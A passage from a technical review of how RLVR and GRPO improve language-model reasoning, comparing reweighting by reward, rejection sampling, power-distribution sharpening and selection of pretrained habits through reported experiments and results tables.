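| B (right) | 1% | 148.4 | 17.7% |
| C (wrong) | 60% | 1 | 7.2% |
| D (wrong) | 35% | 1 | 4.2% |

Response A is four times as likely as B both before and after training, because the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same number. The ideal policy therefore keeps all the variety among the model's right answers. A right response that started with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero, whatever the multiplier. This doesn't happen in language models, because the softmax function that produces their token probabilities never gives exactly zero, as *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out.

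The result depends heavily on $\beta$. The model in the example would reach only 12.5% at a $\beta$ of 1, but 99.9% at 0.1. The value in *DeepSeekMath*, 0.04, multiplies the odds of success by about 72 billion, although GRPO sets the penalty against advantages instead of raw rewards, so these figures don't carry over exactly. With such a small penalty, an ideal policy would almost always solve any problem that the base model could solve one time in a billion. Real policies do much worse, so the KL penalty can't be their main limitation.

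### Where GRPO departs from the ideal

Real training changes the proportions among right responses. A simple policy might have one adjustable score for each response and turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax. An average gradient step then changes the score of response $y$ in proportion to $\pi(y)A(y)$, its probability times its advantage. A and B have the same advantage, but the policy produces A four times as often, so A's score rises four times as fast and its lead over B widens. The ideal formula would raise both scores by the same amount.

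Small groups add to the problem. At a probability of 1%, B appears in only about 8% of groups of eight, and whenever A appears without it, the update makes A more likely, with some of that added probability coming from B. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, cite work by He and colleagues that found a bias of this kind in GRPO, which gave extra probability to responses that the base model already ranked highly.

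A KL penalty would counteract some of this. Without one, every policy that always answers correctly gets the same score, whether it gives one solution or fifty. Replacing the reference model with the current policy, as DeepSeek did when training R1, applies the multiplier again, so two full rounds at a $\beta$ of 0.2 are equivalent to one at 0.1.

The most important difference is that a language model has no separate score for each response. All its responses depend on the same weights, so an update that favours one response also changes the probabilities of responses the policy has never generated, including its answers to other problems. The formula describes how training on one problem changes the responses to that problem. But researchers measure RLVR's gains on new problems, and reweighting explains those gains only if the changes carry over to the new problems.

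### Reweighting across problems

Because all problems share the same weights, it matters how much each one influences them. Only groups with mixed results produce an update, and for a problem that the policy solves with probability $p$, the chance that a group of eight is mixed is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

| Chance of solving the problem | Groups with mixed results | Average push, relative to a 50% problem |
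|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 6% |
| 5% | 34% | 25% |
| 10% | 57% | 45% |
| 25% | 90% | 82% |
| 50% | 99% | 100% |

The last column is based on the total advantage that goes to the right responses in a group, averaged over all groups, including those that produce no update. The figures are symmetric around a 50% solve rate, so a problem that the policy solves 99% of the time has the same figures as one it solves 1% of the time. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the preference for middling difficulty would be a little stronger. The push would be proportional to $p(1-p)$, and a 1% problem would get 4% of the push of a 50% problem. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses $p(1-p)$ to measure how much the rewards in a group vary.

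GRPO thus filters its training problems, and the selection changes as the policy improves. Easy problems stop producing updates once the policy always solves them, and some hard ones start to produce updates once it sometimes solves them. In *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), Chaudhry measured this on 100 problems of mixed difficulty. In the first 25 steps, 26–29% of groups had eight identical rewards and so produced no update. In the last 25 of 300 steps, the share was 61–70%.

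### Training only on correct answers

If RLVR only moves probability towards right answers, a simpler method might work just as well. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, developers sample many responses, keep those that the verifier accepts, and train the model to imitate them. Shu and colleagues note that the target policy differs from the KL-regularised one, which by design leaves some probability on wrong responses. In the four-response example, imitating only the right answers would give A 80% of the probability, B 20%, and C and D none. In theory, rejection sampling is therefore the more effective method.

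Chaudhry compared rejection sampling with GRPO by training Qwen3-4B-Base on a synthetic counting task. In each problem, the model must filter and transform a range of whole numbers in several steps, then give a single number, such as the sum or the median. GRPO ran for 300 steps of 64 responses, or 19,200 in all, with no KL penalty. For the rejection-sampling runs, Chaudhry drew 192 responses per problem from the base model before training and tried nine combinations of settings for each set of problems, but did no such tuning for GRPO.

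The table gives accuracy on 300 new problems when the model always picks its likeliest next token. The base model scored 67.3%.

| Training problems | Rejection sampling | GRPO | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 |
| The 73 mixed problems that the base model solved 1–7 times out of 8 | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 |

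Rejection sampling hardly improved on the base model. GRPO's responses were longer and more often exceeded the length limit, which counted as failure. But GRPO still led by at least 6 points when Chaudhry marked all of its overlong responses wrong and all of rejection sampling's overlong responses right.

The 73 problems in the last row are the ones most likely to give GRPO a mixed group at the start. If GRPO's advantage came from choosing such problems, giving rejection sampling the same problems should have closed most of the gap. Chaudhry had predicted that it would, but rejection sampling's score fell by 2.7 points. Rerunning the tests on a different machine could change a score by up to 2.3 points, so the filter may have had no effect. The filter also made almost no difference for GRPO, presumably because the other problems already had little or no effect on its training.

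Filtering problems still leaves the easier ones overrepresented among the correct responses. A problem that the base model solves 90% of the time contributes 90 times as many as one that it solves 1% of the time. In the mixed set, 34 of the 100 problems were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 responses that rejection sampling kept. On hard test problems, the base model scored 29.0% and the rejection-sampling models scored 23.3–29.7%, while the GRPO models scored 58.0% after training on the mixed problems and 52.7% after training on the filtered ones. Capping the number of responses per problem might therefore have narrowed the gap, but Chaudhry did not try it.

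Chaudhry's results also fit the central claim of reweighting. Accuracy on a single random sample rose from 42.5% for the base model to between 70.1% and 77.1% after GRPO. With 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the base model solved 98.0% and the GRPO models solved slightly fewer.

Rejection sampling does much better when the responses come from the current policy. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) used a pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems and, at every iteration, drew four new responses to each of 1,024 problems. RAFT is rejection sampling repeated in this way, and RAFT++ adds clipping and a correction for responses that an earlier version of the policy generated. They trained two models and averaged their accuracy over three mathematics tests.

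| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ never trains on a wrong response, yet it came within a point of GRPO on both models. Fresh samples probably explain much of why Chaudhry's result was so different. When Chaudhry repeated rejection sampling for three rounds, each time sampling from the latest model, the score rose by 3.2 points, about 30% of the gap with GRPO. GRPO refreshes its samples at every step. The difference in the number of problems, 100 against 860,000, may also matter.

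### What penalising wrong answers adds

Xiong and colleagues found that RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but slowed after about 100 iterations and fell behind. Its entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's choices are, had dropped quickly. A policy that answers in only a few ways produces fewer new solutions for the verifier to reward. Relaxing the upper clipping limit, which lets unlikely tokens gain more probability, kept the entropy higher and improved the later stages of training.

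The softmax may explain why training on wrong answers helps preserve variety. Raising the score of one right response takes probability from all other responses, including other right ones. Lowering the score of a wrong response moves probability to all the others in proportion to what they already have, so the balance among right responses stays the same. Chaudhry cites an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which training only on correct responses raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k for larger $k$, while training only on penalties for wrong responses often matched GRPO.

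Some penalties do harm, though. Xiong and colleagues also trained Llama with plain REINFORCE, a basic algorithm, giving each right response +1 and each wrong one −1. If every response to a problem is wrong, this makes them all less likely without reinforcing a right one. Dropping such problems gave the largest improvement of any change they tried. Dropping problems with only right responses and dividing by the standard deviation each did little. They concluded that GRPO's main advantage over REINFORCE is that it ignores problems for which every response is wrong.

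One of their results does not fit this conclusion. Subtracting the group's average from each reward also removes every all-wrong group's contribution to the update, but when they made only that change to REINFORCE, the reward did not improve. The evidence for ignoring all-wrong groups is therefore weaker than the evidence for sampling from the current policy, which is supported by both sets of experiments.

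### Sharpening without a reward

Reweighting by reward is easy to confuse with sharpening, which makes a model's likeliest responses still likelier whether or not they are right. The usual mathematical description of sharpening is the power distribution, which raises each response's probability to a power $\alpha$ greater than 1 and rescales:

$$\pi_\alpha(y)=\frac{\pi(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'}\pi(y')^\alpha}$$

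If a model gives one response with probability 0.6 and another with 0.4, then at $\alpha=4$ the first rises to

$$\frac{0.6^4}{0.6^4+0.4^4}=\frac{0.1296}{0.1552}\approx0.84$$

Accuracy rises from 60% to 84% if the first response is right, but falls from 40% to 16% if the second is. In the earlier example with four responses, sharpening at $\alpha=4$ would raise the probability of the wrong response C from 60% to about 90% and almost eliminate the two right ones.

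Xiao and colleagues worked out exactly when sharpening helps. Let $P$ be the chance of a right response under the sharpened distribution, and let $\delta$ be the average log probability that the unsharpened model gives to the right responses minus the average that it gives to the wrong ones, where both averages are over samples from the sharpened distribution. Then

$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha}=P(1-P)\,\delta$$

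More sharpening helps on a problem only while $\delta$ is positive, meaning that the model assigns higher probability, on average, to its right answers than to its wrong ones. In a test of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 20 problems sampled from MATH-500, the best of five values of $\alpha$ from 1 to 16 varied from problem to problem.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, used the power distribution to test how much of GRPO's gain sharpening could reproduce without training or a verifier. Lowering a model's temperature also sharpens it, by raising each token's probability to a power, but does not produce the power distribution. Suppose a first step X leads to one solution with probability 0.4, while a first step Y leads to two solutions with probability 0.3 each. At $\alpha=4$, low-temperature sampling weights X by $0.4^4$ and Y by $0.6^4$, so it selects Y 84% of the time. The power distribution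 weights X by $0.4^4$ and Y by $0.3^4+0.3^4$, so it selects X 61% of the time, because X leads to the most likely single solution. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, show that the two methods differ by exactly one factor for each token, which depends on how likely the best continuations after that token are.

Computing the power distribution exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all possible responses, so Karan and Du approximated it by repeated revision. Their program picks a random point in a partial response and has the model rewrite everything after it. It then keeps or discards the new version at random, with odds that depend mainly on the two versions' probabilities raised to the power $\alpha$. It does this ten times for each block of 192 tokens, and the model generates nearly nine times as many tokens as usual for a typical answer to a MATH-500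 problem.

They tested three models with $\alpha=4$ and compared them with versions trained with GRPO on the MATH training problems. HumanEval is the set of 164 programming problems that Chen and colleagues used to test Codex, and GPQA here is a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
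| | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| | GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| | GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| | GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

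On MATH-500, power sampling reproduced about 87% of GRPO's gain for both Qwen models. Lowering the temperature alone reproduced 67% of the gain for the mathematics model and 54% for the general one. The HumanEval comparison is less informative because the GRPO models were trained only on mathematics. Phi is also a poor test because GRPO barely improved its mathematics and made its programming worse.

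The Qwen results still suggest that these models' most likely solutions are usually right, and that ordinary sampling at full temperature hides this. The effect is smaller for some other models. Xiao and colleagues report that power sampling raised DeepSeek-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 36.2% to 42.4%, a gain of 6 points compared with 21 for Qwen2.5-7B. They also report that lowering the temperature added less than half a point.

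### A simpler explanation of the sampling gains

In October 2026 Talwar and colleagues argued that power sampling works for a simpler reason than its theory suggests. They found that neither Karan and Du's procedure nor a faster method, Power-SMC, came close to sampling from the power distribution. At $\alpha=4$, Karan and Du's procedure behaves almost like a hill climber, which keeps a revision if the model assigns it a higher probability and otherwise discards it. Power-SMC develops many partial responses in parallel and copies the promising ones. In a run with 64 partial responses, all the final responses descended from six distinct beginnings.

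If so, merely selecting likely responses should work about as well. Talwar and colleagues generated 16 responses in parallel at low temperature and, after every 64 tokens, kept the four likeliest and made copies of them. They also tried ordinary best-of-N selection, which generates complete responses and picks the one with the highest average log probability per token. On MATH-500 they compared both with Power-SMC:

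| Model | Base | Low temperature | Power-SMC | Best-of-N | Best-of-N with copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.0% | 63.1% | 70.6% | 67.2% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 75.4% | 76.9% | 77.0% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 38.9% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% |

Selection with copying scored within a point of Power-SMC on all three models. The table does not include Karan and Du's sampler, so the argument against that sampler is based on its hill-climbing behaviour.

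Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the power distribution itself. By the formula for the ideal policy, a reward of $\beta(\alpha-1)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ makes the best policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^\alpha$, so sharpening is equivalent to reinforcement learning with the model's own log probability as the reward. The results varied by model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 78.4% on MATH-500 and rose from 35.9% to 41.0% on GPQA, the best scores of any method they tried. Phi scored lower on MATH-500 than it had with Power-SMC. The Qwen base model collapsed into very short answers, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole response, so a strongly sharpened policy favours short ones.

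This last result counts against the idea that GRPO simply turns a base model into its power distribution, since responses usually get longer under GRPO. But the critique leaves most of the sampling gains intact and changes only the explanation for them. Choosing responses to which the base model assigns high probability, without a verifier, raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 31 points.

### How much of a trained policy sharpening explains

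GRPO and sharpening may change a model in different ways even when they lead to similar scores. Karan and Du found that the base model gave very high probability to most of the GRPO model's answers, as expected from sharpening. But reweighting by reward would have the same result wherever likely answers tend to be right, so the finding can't distinguish between the two.

In July 2026, Shen, Li and colleagues compared the policies directly in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They used chess because each position has few enough legal moves to estimate a policy's probability for every one. They pretrained small language models on human games, tuned them on examples of reasoning written as sequences of moves, and then trained them with GRPO on puzzles. The reward was 1 only if every move of the solution was right.

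In a model with 50 million parameters, the single exponent that brought the policy from before GRPO closest to the one after it was 1.05 after 50 steps and 1.35 after 750, so GRPO sharpened the policy on average. But applying that exponent at all positions removed only 17% of the difference between the two policies. When each position had its own exponent, the median reduction was 49%, but the middle half of positions ranged from 8% to 93%, so how well sharpening described the change varied widely between positions.

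Puzzle difficulty explains part of this variation. On easy puzzles, GRPO mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. Sharpening raises probabilities to a power, which never changes their order, so these moves are good evidence that the correctness reward contributed something the model's own preferences could not.

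On hard puzzles, GRPO also more often strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred. Under the ideal formula for reweighting, this can't happen on a training problem. But these were test puzzles, not in the training set, so the probabilities of their moves could change only because training on other puzzles changed the model's shared weights. Neither formula describes how that happens.

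## Selection of behaviours learned in pretraining

According to the selection explanation, RLVR brings out habits learned in pretraining, such as checking arithmetic, abandoning an approach that isn't working, reasoning in computer code, or putting the final answer in a box. A model can use these habits on any problem, so selection could explain the gains on new problems that reweighting individual answers does not explain.

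Suppose a model checks its work in 5% of its responses, and is right 50% of the time when it checks and 20% of the time when it doesn't. Its average reward is 0.215, with a standard deviation of 0.411. Under GRPO, the expected advantage is $(0.5-0.215)/0.411 \approx +0.69$ for a response with checking and about −0.04 for one without. Training therefore makes checking more likely, and this can carry over to new problems. If the model ends up always checking, and if the checking is what makes those responses better, its accuracy rises from 21.5% to 50%. A model that checks its work only once in 10,000 responses would gain almost nothing from the same training, because fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight responses would contain a check.

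This explanation makes three predictions. A few training problems should be enough to improve reasoning, since training only has to bring out habits that work across problems. The same reward should help some base models far more than others, depending on the habits they learned in pretraining. Training should also change little inside the model, because the model already has the abilities it needs. Reweighting also predicts a small internal change, so the first two predictions are better for telling the two explanations apart.

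### Why Qwen improved and Llama did not

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) compares two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, given the same training on Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few numbers by basic arithmetic to reach a target. (With 25, 30, 3 and 4, one way to reach 32 is $(30-25+3)\times 4$.) Both models started with low scores, but after 250 steps of PPO, Qwen's accuracy was about 60% and Llama's about 30%. Qwen's accuracy began to rise quickly around step 30, when its responses also became much longer.

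The researchers used another language model to count four behaviours in the responses: verification (checking a result), backtracking (abandoning an approach that has failed), setting subgoals, and backward chaining (working back from the target). Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters generally showed more of these behaviours than the small one, but it did not close the gap with Qwen and still rarely backtracked.

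Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone can't show that the habits caused the gain. Gandhi and colleagues therefore taught Llama the habits before repeating the training, by briefly fine-tuning it on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to show particular behaviours. When the solutions included backtracking, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. In two control experiments, the examples had either no reasoning or a string of placeholder tokens as long as the real reasoning. Llama then finished at about 30–35%, so the benefit came from the reasoning's content, not its length.

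In another version, every example solution was wrong but still showed the right habits. After reinforcement learning, Llama did just as well as it had with correct examples. The fine-tuning therefore did not work by teaching Llama right answers. (A failed attempt at Countdown can still contain sound arithmetic and a sensible search, so the examples were not necessarily bad reasoning.)

When the examples included all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two. The experiment doesn't establish whether verification would have been enough without backtracking, because every set of examples that taught a behaviour included backtracking. Countdown also suits trial and error unusually well. Finally, 250 steps are too few to tell whether Llama would eventually have developed these behaviours by itself.

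A final experiment tested whether the habits could come from more general text. Gandhi and colleagues selected mathematical web pages that showed the four behaviours, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions with worked reasoning, and continued Llama's pretraining on the result. A control set contained pages with little sign of the behaviours, rewritten in the same way. Each set had 8.3 million tokens, which is tiny for pretraining. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, the Llama trained on the first set performed about as well as Qwen, while the one trained on the control set improved only a little, which rules out the rewriting itself as the cause.

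### Training on a single problem

If training only has to bring out behaviours the model learned in pretraining, one problem might be enough. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Every batch contained 128 copies of the same problem, and the model generated eight responses to each copy. With the best single problem, the model's score rose from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500 and from 17.6% to 35.7% on average across six mathematics tests. Training on 1,209 problems instead gave 73.6% and 35.9%.

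The problem they studied most closely was to find the wind speed that exerts a certain pressure on a sail. It is not hard, and the untrained model usually got every step right except the last, which was to calculate the cube root of 2,048. The reference answer of 12.8 was slightly off, because the cube root is closer to 12.7.

The gains spread well beyond the topic of the training problem. Wang and colleagues trained on 14 problems, one at a time. Twelve of them raised the MATH-500 score by 28 to 38 points, and each of these improved scores in every branch of mathematics in the test. The other two, one with a wrong reference answer and one that was too hard, almost never produced a reward. The best single problem also raised the score on an easy set of school science questions from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on all 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026)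 reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology.

The model was nearly always right on its one training problem within 100 steps, but its test scores kept rising for more than a thousand steps after that. Training could continue because Wang and colleagues had added an entropy bonus, a term that rewards varied token choices and so causes occasional mistakes. One wrong response in a group is enough to produce an update. After about 1,400 steps on the sail problem, the model's working for it had become multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in, yet its answers to test problems remained readable and accurate. By that point, the model had written about 1.4 million responses to the problem, so it had trained extensively on very little data.

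### How much of the gain was format

A large part of this improvement had little to do with mathematics. Wang and colleagues compared training on the sail problem with several simpler changes to the same model:

| What the model received | MATH-500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| The sail problem and its own solution as an example in the prompt | 59.0% | 25.5% |
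| Entropy bonus alone for 20 steps, with no reward | 63.4% | 25.0% |
| Sail problem, with a reward for any readable final answer | 65.4% | 29.2% |
| Only the cube root from the sail problem, correctness reward | 65.4% | 30.0% |
| Sail problem, correctness reward | 72.8% | 35.0% |
| 1,209 problems, correctness reward | 73.6% | 35.9% |

The most informative row is the fourth, where a reward for any answer that the checker could read, right or wrong, produced 80% of the gain on MATH-500 and two-thirds of the average gain. The untrained model put a final answer in a box in only 60% of its MATH-500 responses, and about 40% of its responses ended in endless repetition. A larger model that looked for a correct answer anywhere in the response found one only 35.8% of the time, so the untrained model was not simply leaving correct answers outside the box. Much of the "format" that it learned was therefore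 to finish its solutions.

The correctness reward still added 7.4 points on MATH-500 and 5.8 on average. When the reference answer was 4, a wrong answer that the model could learn to give, the best MATH-500 score was 57.0%, well below the score with the format reward. When the reference was a wrong answer that the model never produced, the score was 64.4%, about the same as with the entropy bonus alone.

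It's less clear whether more checking produced this extra gain. Wang and colleagues counted the words "rethink", "recheck" and "recalculate" in the test responses. The words became more common late in training on one problem but slightly less common in training on 1,209 problems, although the two methods reached nearly the same scores. Either checking contributed little, or the model checked its work without using those words. In Countdown, Qwen similarly stopped describing its checks later and just tried one combination after another.

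### Differences between base models

The results varied widely between models. The table gives averages over the same six tests. The last column is the gain from the sail problem as a share of the gain from all 1,209 problems.

| Model | Before | Sail problem | 1,209 problems | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.0% | 35.9% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% | 87% |
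| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0% | 15.0% | 22.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 49.1% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6% | 37.1% | 38.2% | 58% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% | 65% |

(These are the scores at whichever point in training gave the best average on the tests themselves, so all the trained scores are probably a little too high.)

Training on one problem worked nearly as well as training on 1,209 only for the two Qwen mathematics base models. The larger set was clearly better for the fourth model in the table, which had already learned from long worked solutions and so had less need to acquire basic habits. The "Instruct" version of the small mathematics model had been tuned further, and before RLVR it already performed about as well as the base version did after RLVR. These differences fit the selection explanation well.

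Llama's tiny gain in Wang and colleagues' experiment also seems to fit this explanation, but other experiments contradict it. When Xiong and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO on a far larger pool of problems, its average on their tests more than doubled. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and two Qwen3 base models with the same recipe, and all three gained about 13 points on MATH-500. So Llama's pretraining did not limit it to a small gain. Qwen may have gained more in Wang and colleagues' experiment partly because it started poorly. Only about 2% of Llama's responses ended in repetition, so Llama had much less to gain from learning to finish a solution. Researchers also dispute Qwen's starting scores, which depend heavily on the prompt.

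### A few decisions in each response

If RLVR selects habits, most of its effect should occur at the points where the model starts on one approach rather than another. Zhang and colleagues looked for such points in Qwen3-4B-Base and a GRPO-trained version, using 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. The trained model consistently opened its responses with "Alright, I have this problem". It also wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per response, versus 0.3 for the base model.

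In the main experiment, the base model wrote the response, but the program inserted the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. This happened at about 4% of positions. The researchers also tried forcing only the opening word, and inserting the base model's own most likely token at the points of disagreement.

| How the base model wrote its responses | Pass@1 | Share of the gain from RLVR |
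|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 10.0% | – |
| Beginning with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same opening, with its own likeliest token at disagreements | 14.7% | 51% |
| The same opening, with the trained model's token at disagreements | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| The trained model itself | 19.3% | 100% |

A single word unrelated to mathematics produced about a third of the gain, which is hard to explain unless the base model already had a better way of working that the word triggered. No simple habit explained the rest of the gain. Inserting words such as "Wait" according to fixed rules failed to reproduce the benefit of the later tokens, so the trained model had apparently learned when to change course and what to do next.

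The 4% figure also understates the change. The combined responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so the trained model contributed about 250 tokens to each. It chose each token based on all the preceding text, and each choice affected what the base model wrote next. Alone, the base model averaged only 3,248 tokens per response, so a small number of choices nearly doubled the length of its reasoning.

Ordinary sharpening did not have this effect. In Karan and Du's tests, power sampling came close to GRPO on MATH-500. But when Zhang and colleagues used it on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, it did no better than always picking the most likely next token. So on hard problems, the trained model's decisions contain something missing from the base model's overall preferences.

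### Which internal features change

Researchers have also looked for the selected behaviours inside the model. As a model processes a token, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called an activation, to the next layer. The individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They interpret each direction, or feature, by looking at the tokens on which it is most active.

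Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained one dictionary of 12,288 features on activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and from checkpoints saved during 600 steps of GRPO. Because the dictionary is shared, each feature keeps the same number at every checkpoint and can be followed through training. Only about ten features changed substantially, and the largest changes were near the model's output. The features that strengthened responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, mathematical markup and the beginnings of steps. The features that weakened responded to connecting text and to the people, objects and units in the problem.

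To test whether these features caused the improvement, Du and colleagues added the strengthened directions to the untrained model's activations, a method called steering. They graded the answers both strictly, accepting only correct answers in the required wrapper as the training reward did, and leniently, accepting correct answers in any form.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers in the wrapper |
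|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Before training, with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After training | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Strict accuracy more than tripled during training, but lenient accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, well within the margin of error. The model had mostly learned to present answers it could already find. Du and colleagues report that steering recovers around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning, but that gain was almost entirely in format.

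Longer training did improve the reasoning. Progress had stalled because the learning rate had fallen almost to zero. When the researchers restored it and trained for 2,000 more steps, lenient accuracy reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the original model. Strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 40.8% over the same period, so about 30% of that gain came from improvement in finding answers and the rest from format. About 86% of the strengthening of features took place in the first 50 steps, while the reasoning improved slowly, so an experiment that stops early will mostly measure the change in format.

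Some features mattered for the arithmetic itself. Removing a small group of them from the trained model cut its score on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a group of formatting features changed it by less than one percentage point. But strengthening the arithmetic features in the untrained model added only about 6 points, compared with about 34 from training. The trained model kept these features active throughout a response, whereas in the untrained model they faded. Strengthening them by a fixed amount could not reproduce this, so at least part of what training changed was more complicated than the strength of a few features.

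### Problems the base model could already solve

Du and colleagues also found 29 GSM8K problems that the base Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B model got wrong when it always picked the most likely next token, but that the trained model got right. They then sampled 64 responses to each problem from the base model, which solved all 29 at least once and 78% of them within eight attempts.

The test was easy, however. The base model already solved these problems on 23.5% of single random attempts, so they were well within its ability before training. GSM8K is easy enough that simple prompting can produce most of the gain from training. A few worked examples in the prompt raised a base model's score on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the trained model's 76.0%. On MATH-500, the same method raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the trained model scored 61.4%. Prompting thus reproduced 97% of the gain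 on the easy test but only 36% on the harder one. Comparisons that allow many more attempts on harder problems give a better measure of what the base model can solve.

### One vector per layer

Steering with features from a dictionary depends on which features the researchers choose. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) avoided this by finding the steering directions through training. They froze the original model and added one vector to the output of each chosen layer. Each layer's vector was the same for every problem and token. They then trained only these vectors to make the model imitate a version trained with reinforcement learning.

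On most of the tasks, which covered mathematics, science, programming and following instructions, the vectors recovered more than 85% of the gain. For a model with 28 layers and activations of 1,536 numbers, like the one Du and colleagues studied, the vectors would contain about 43,000 numbers in total, compared with about 1.5 billion weights in the model.

This is strong evidence for selection, because a vector that is the same for every input can only change the model's general behaviour, not supply solutions to particular problems. The method worked much worse when the model to imitate had been trained in other ways, so its success can't be explained by fixed vectors being able to imitate any model. Fixed vectors also worked poorly in the layers nearest the output, where few later layers remain to turn the same vector into different effects on different tokens. Letting the vector's strength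 vary from token to token improved the results in those layers.

But a small change to a model can make a large difference to what it can do. The later layers respond to a vector differently in each context, so adding a fixed vector can redirect a whole chain of reasoning, just as forcing the opening word can. The imitation also required a trained model to copy, and reinforcement learning first had to find the behaviour. DeepSeek had already taught some of the starting models to reason at length from worked examples. For those models, the result shows that a small change is enough to improve a model that already reasons, but it doesn't explain how a model with only pretraining learns to do so.

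Any change to a weight matrix is a sum of simple parts, each of which responds to one pattern in the input and pushes the output in one direction. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier finding that the largest part alone can reproduce almost all of the reasoning gain. Researchers must first scale that part up to the size of the whole change, however, because most of that size lies in the other parts.

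The smaller parts may also matter. When Ye and colleagues kept only the enlarged main part in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, its score fell from 86.5% to 83.4% on a test of general knowledge and from 53.4% to 46.7% on following instructions. They conclude that the smaller parts preserve the model's other abilities. But the enlargement itself could also have lowered the scores, since it pushes the model much further in one direction than training did.

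### Whether the model gets better at recognising mistakes

A model might check its work more effectively because it has become better at recognising mistakes, or because it has started to act on signs of a mistake that it could already detect. The second possibility fits the selection explanation better. Bangera and Gupta (2026) tested this possibility in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* using probes, which are simple classifiers used to read information from a model's activations. If a probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it.

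They planted arithmetic errors in correct solutions to GSM8K problems, for example by adding 3 to one of the numbers, and had the model continue from there. They then trained probes to distinguish activations in the corrupted solutions from those in the originals. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random corrupted case above a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

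For errors of this kind, the score stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 at all 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, with no clear trend. The results were similar for two other kinds of error. Another probe, for distinguishing early checkpoints from late ones, scored 0.93 on the final-answer token and close to 0.5 on the steps before it. The method could therefore detect changes from training, but it detected them only at the answer.

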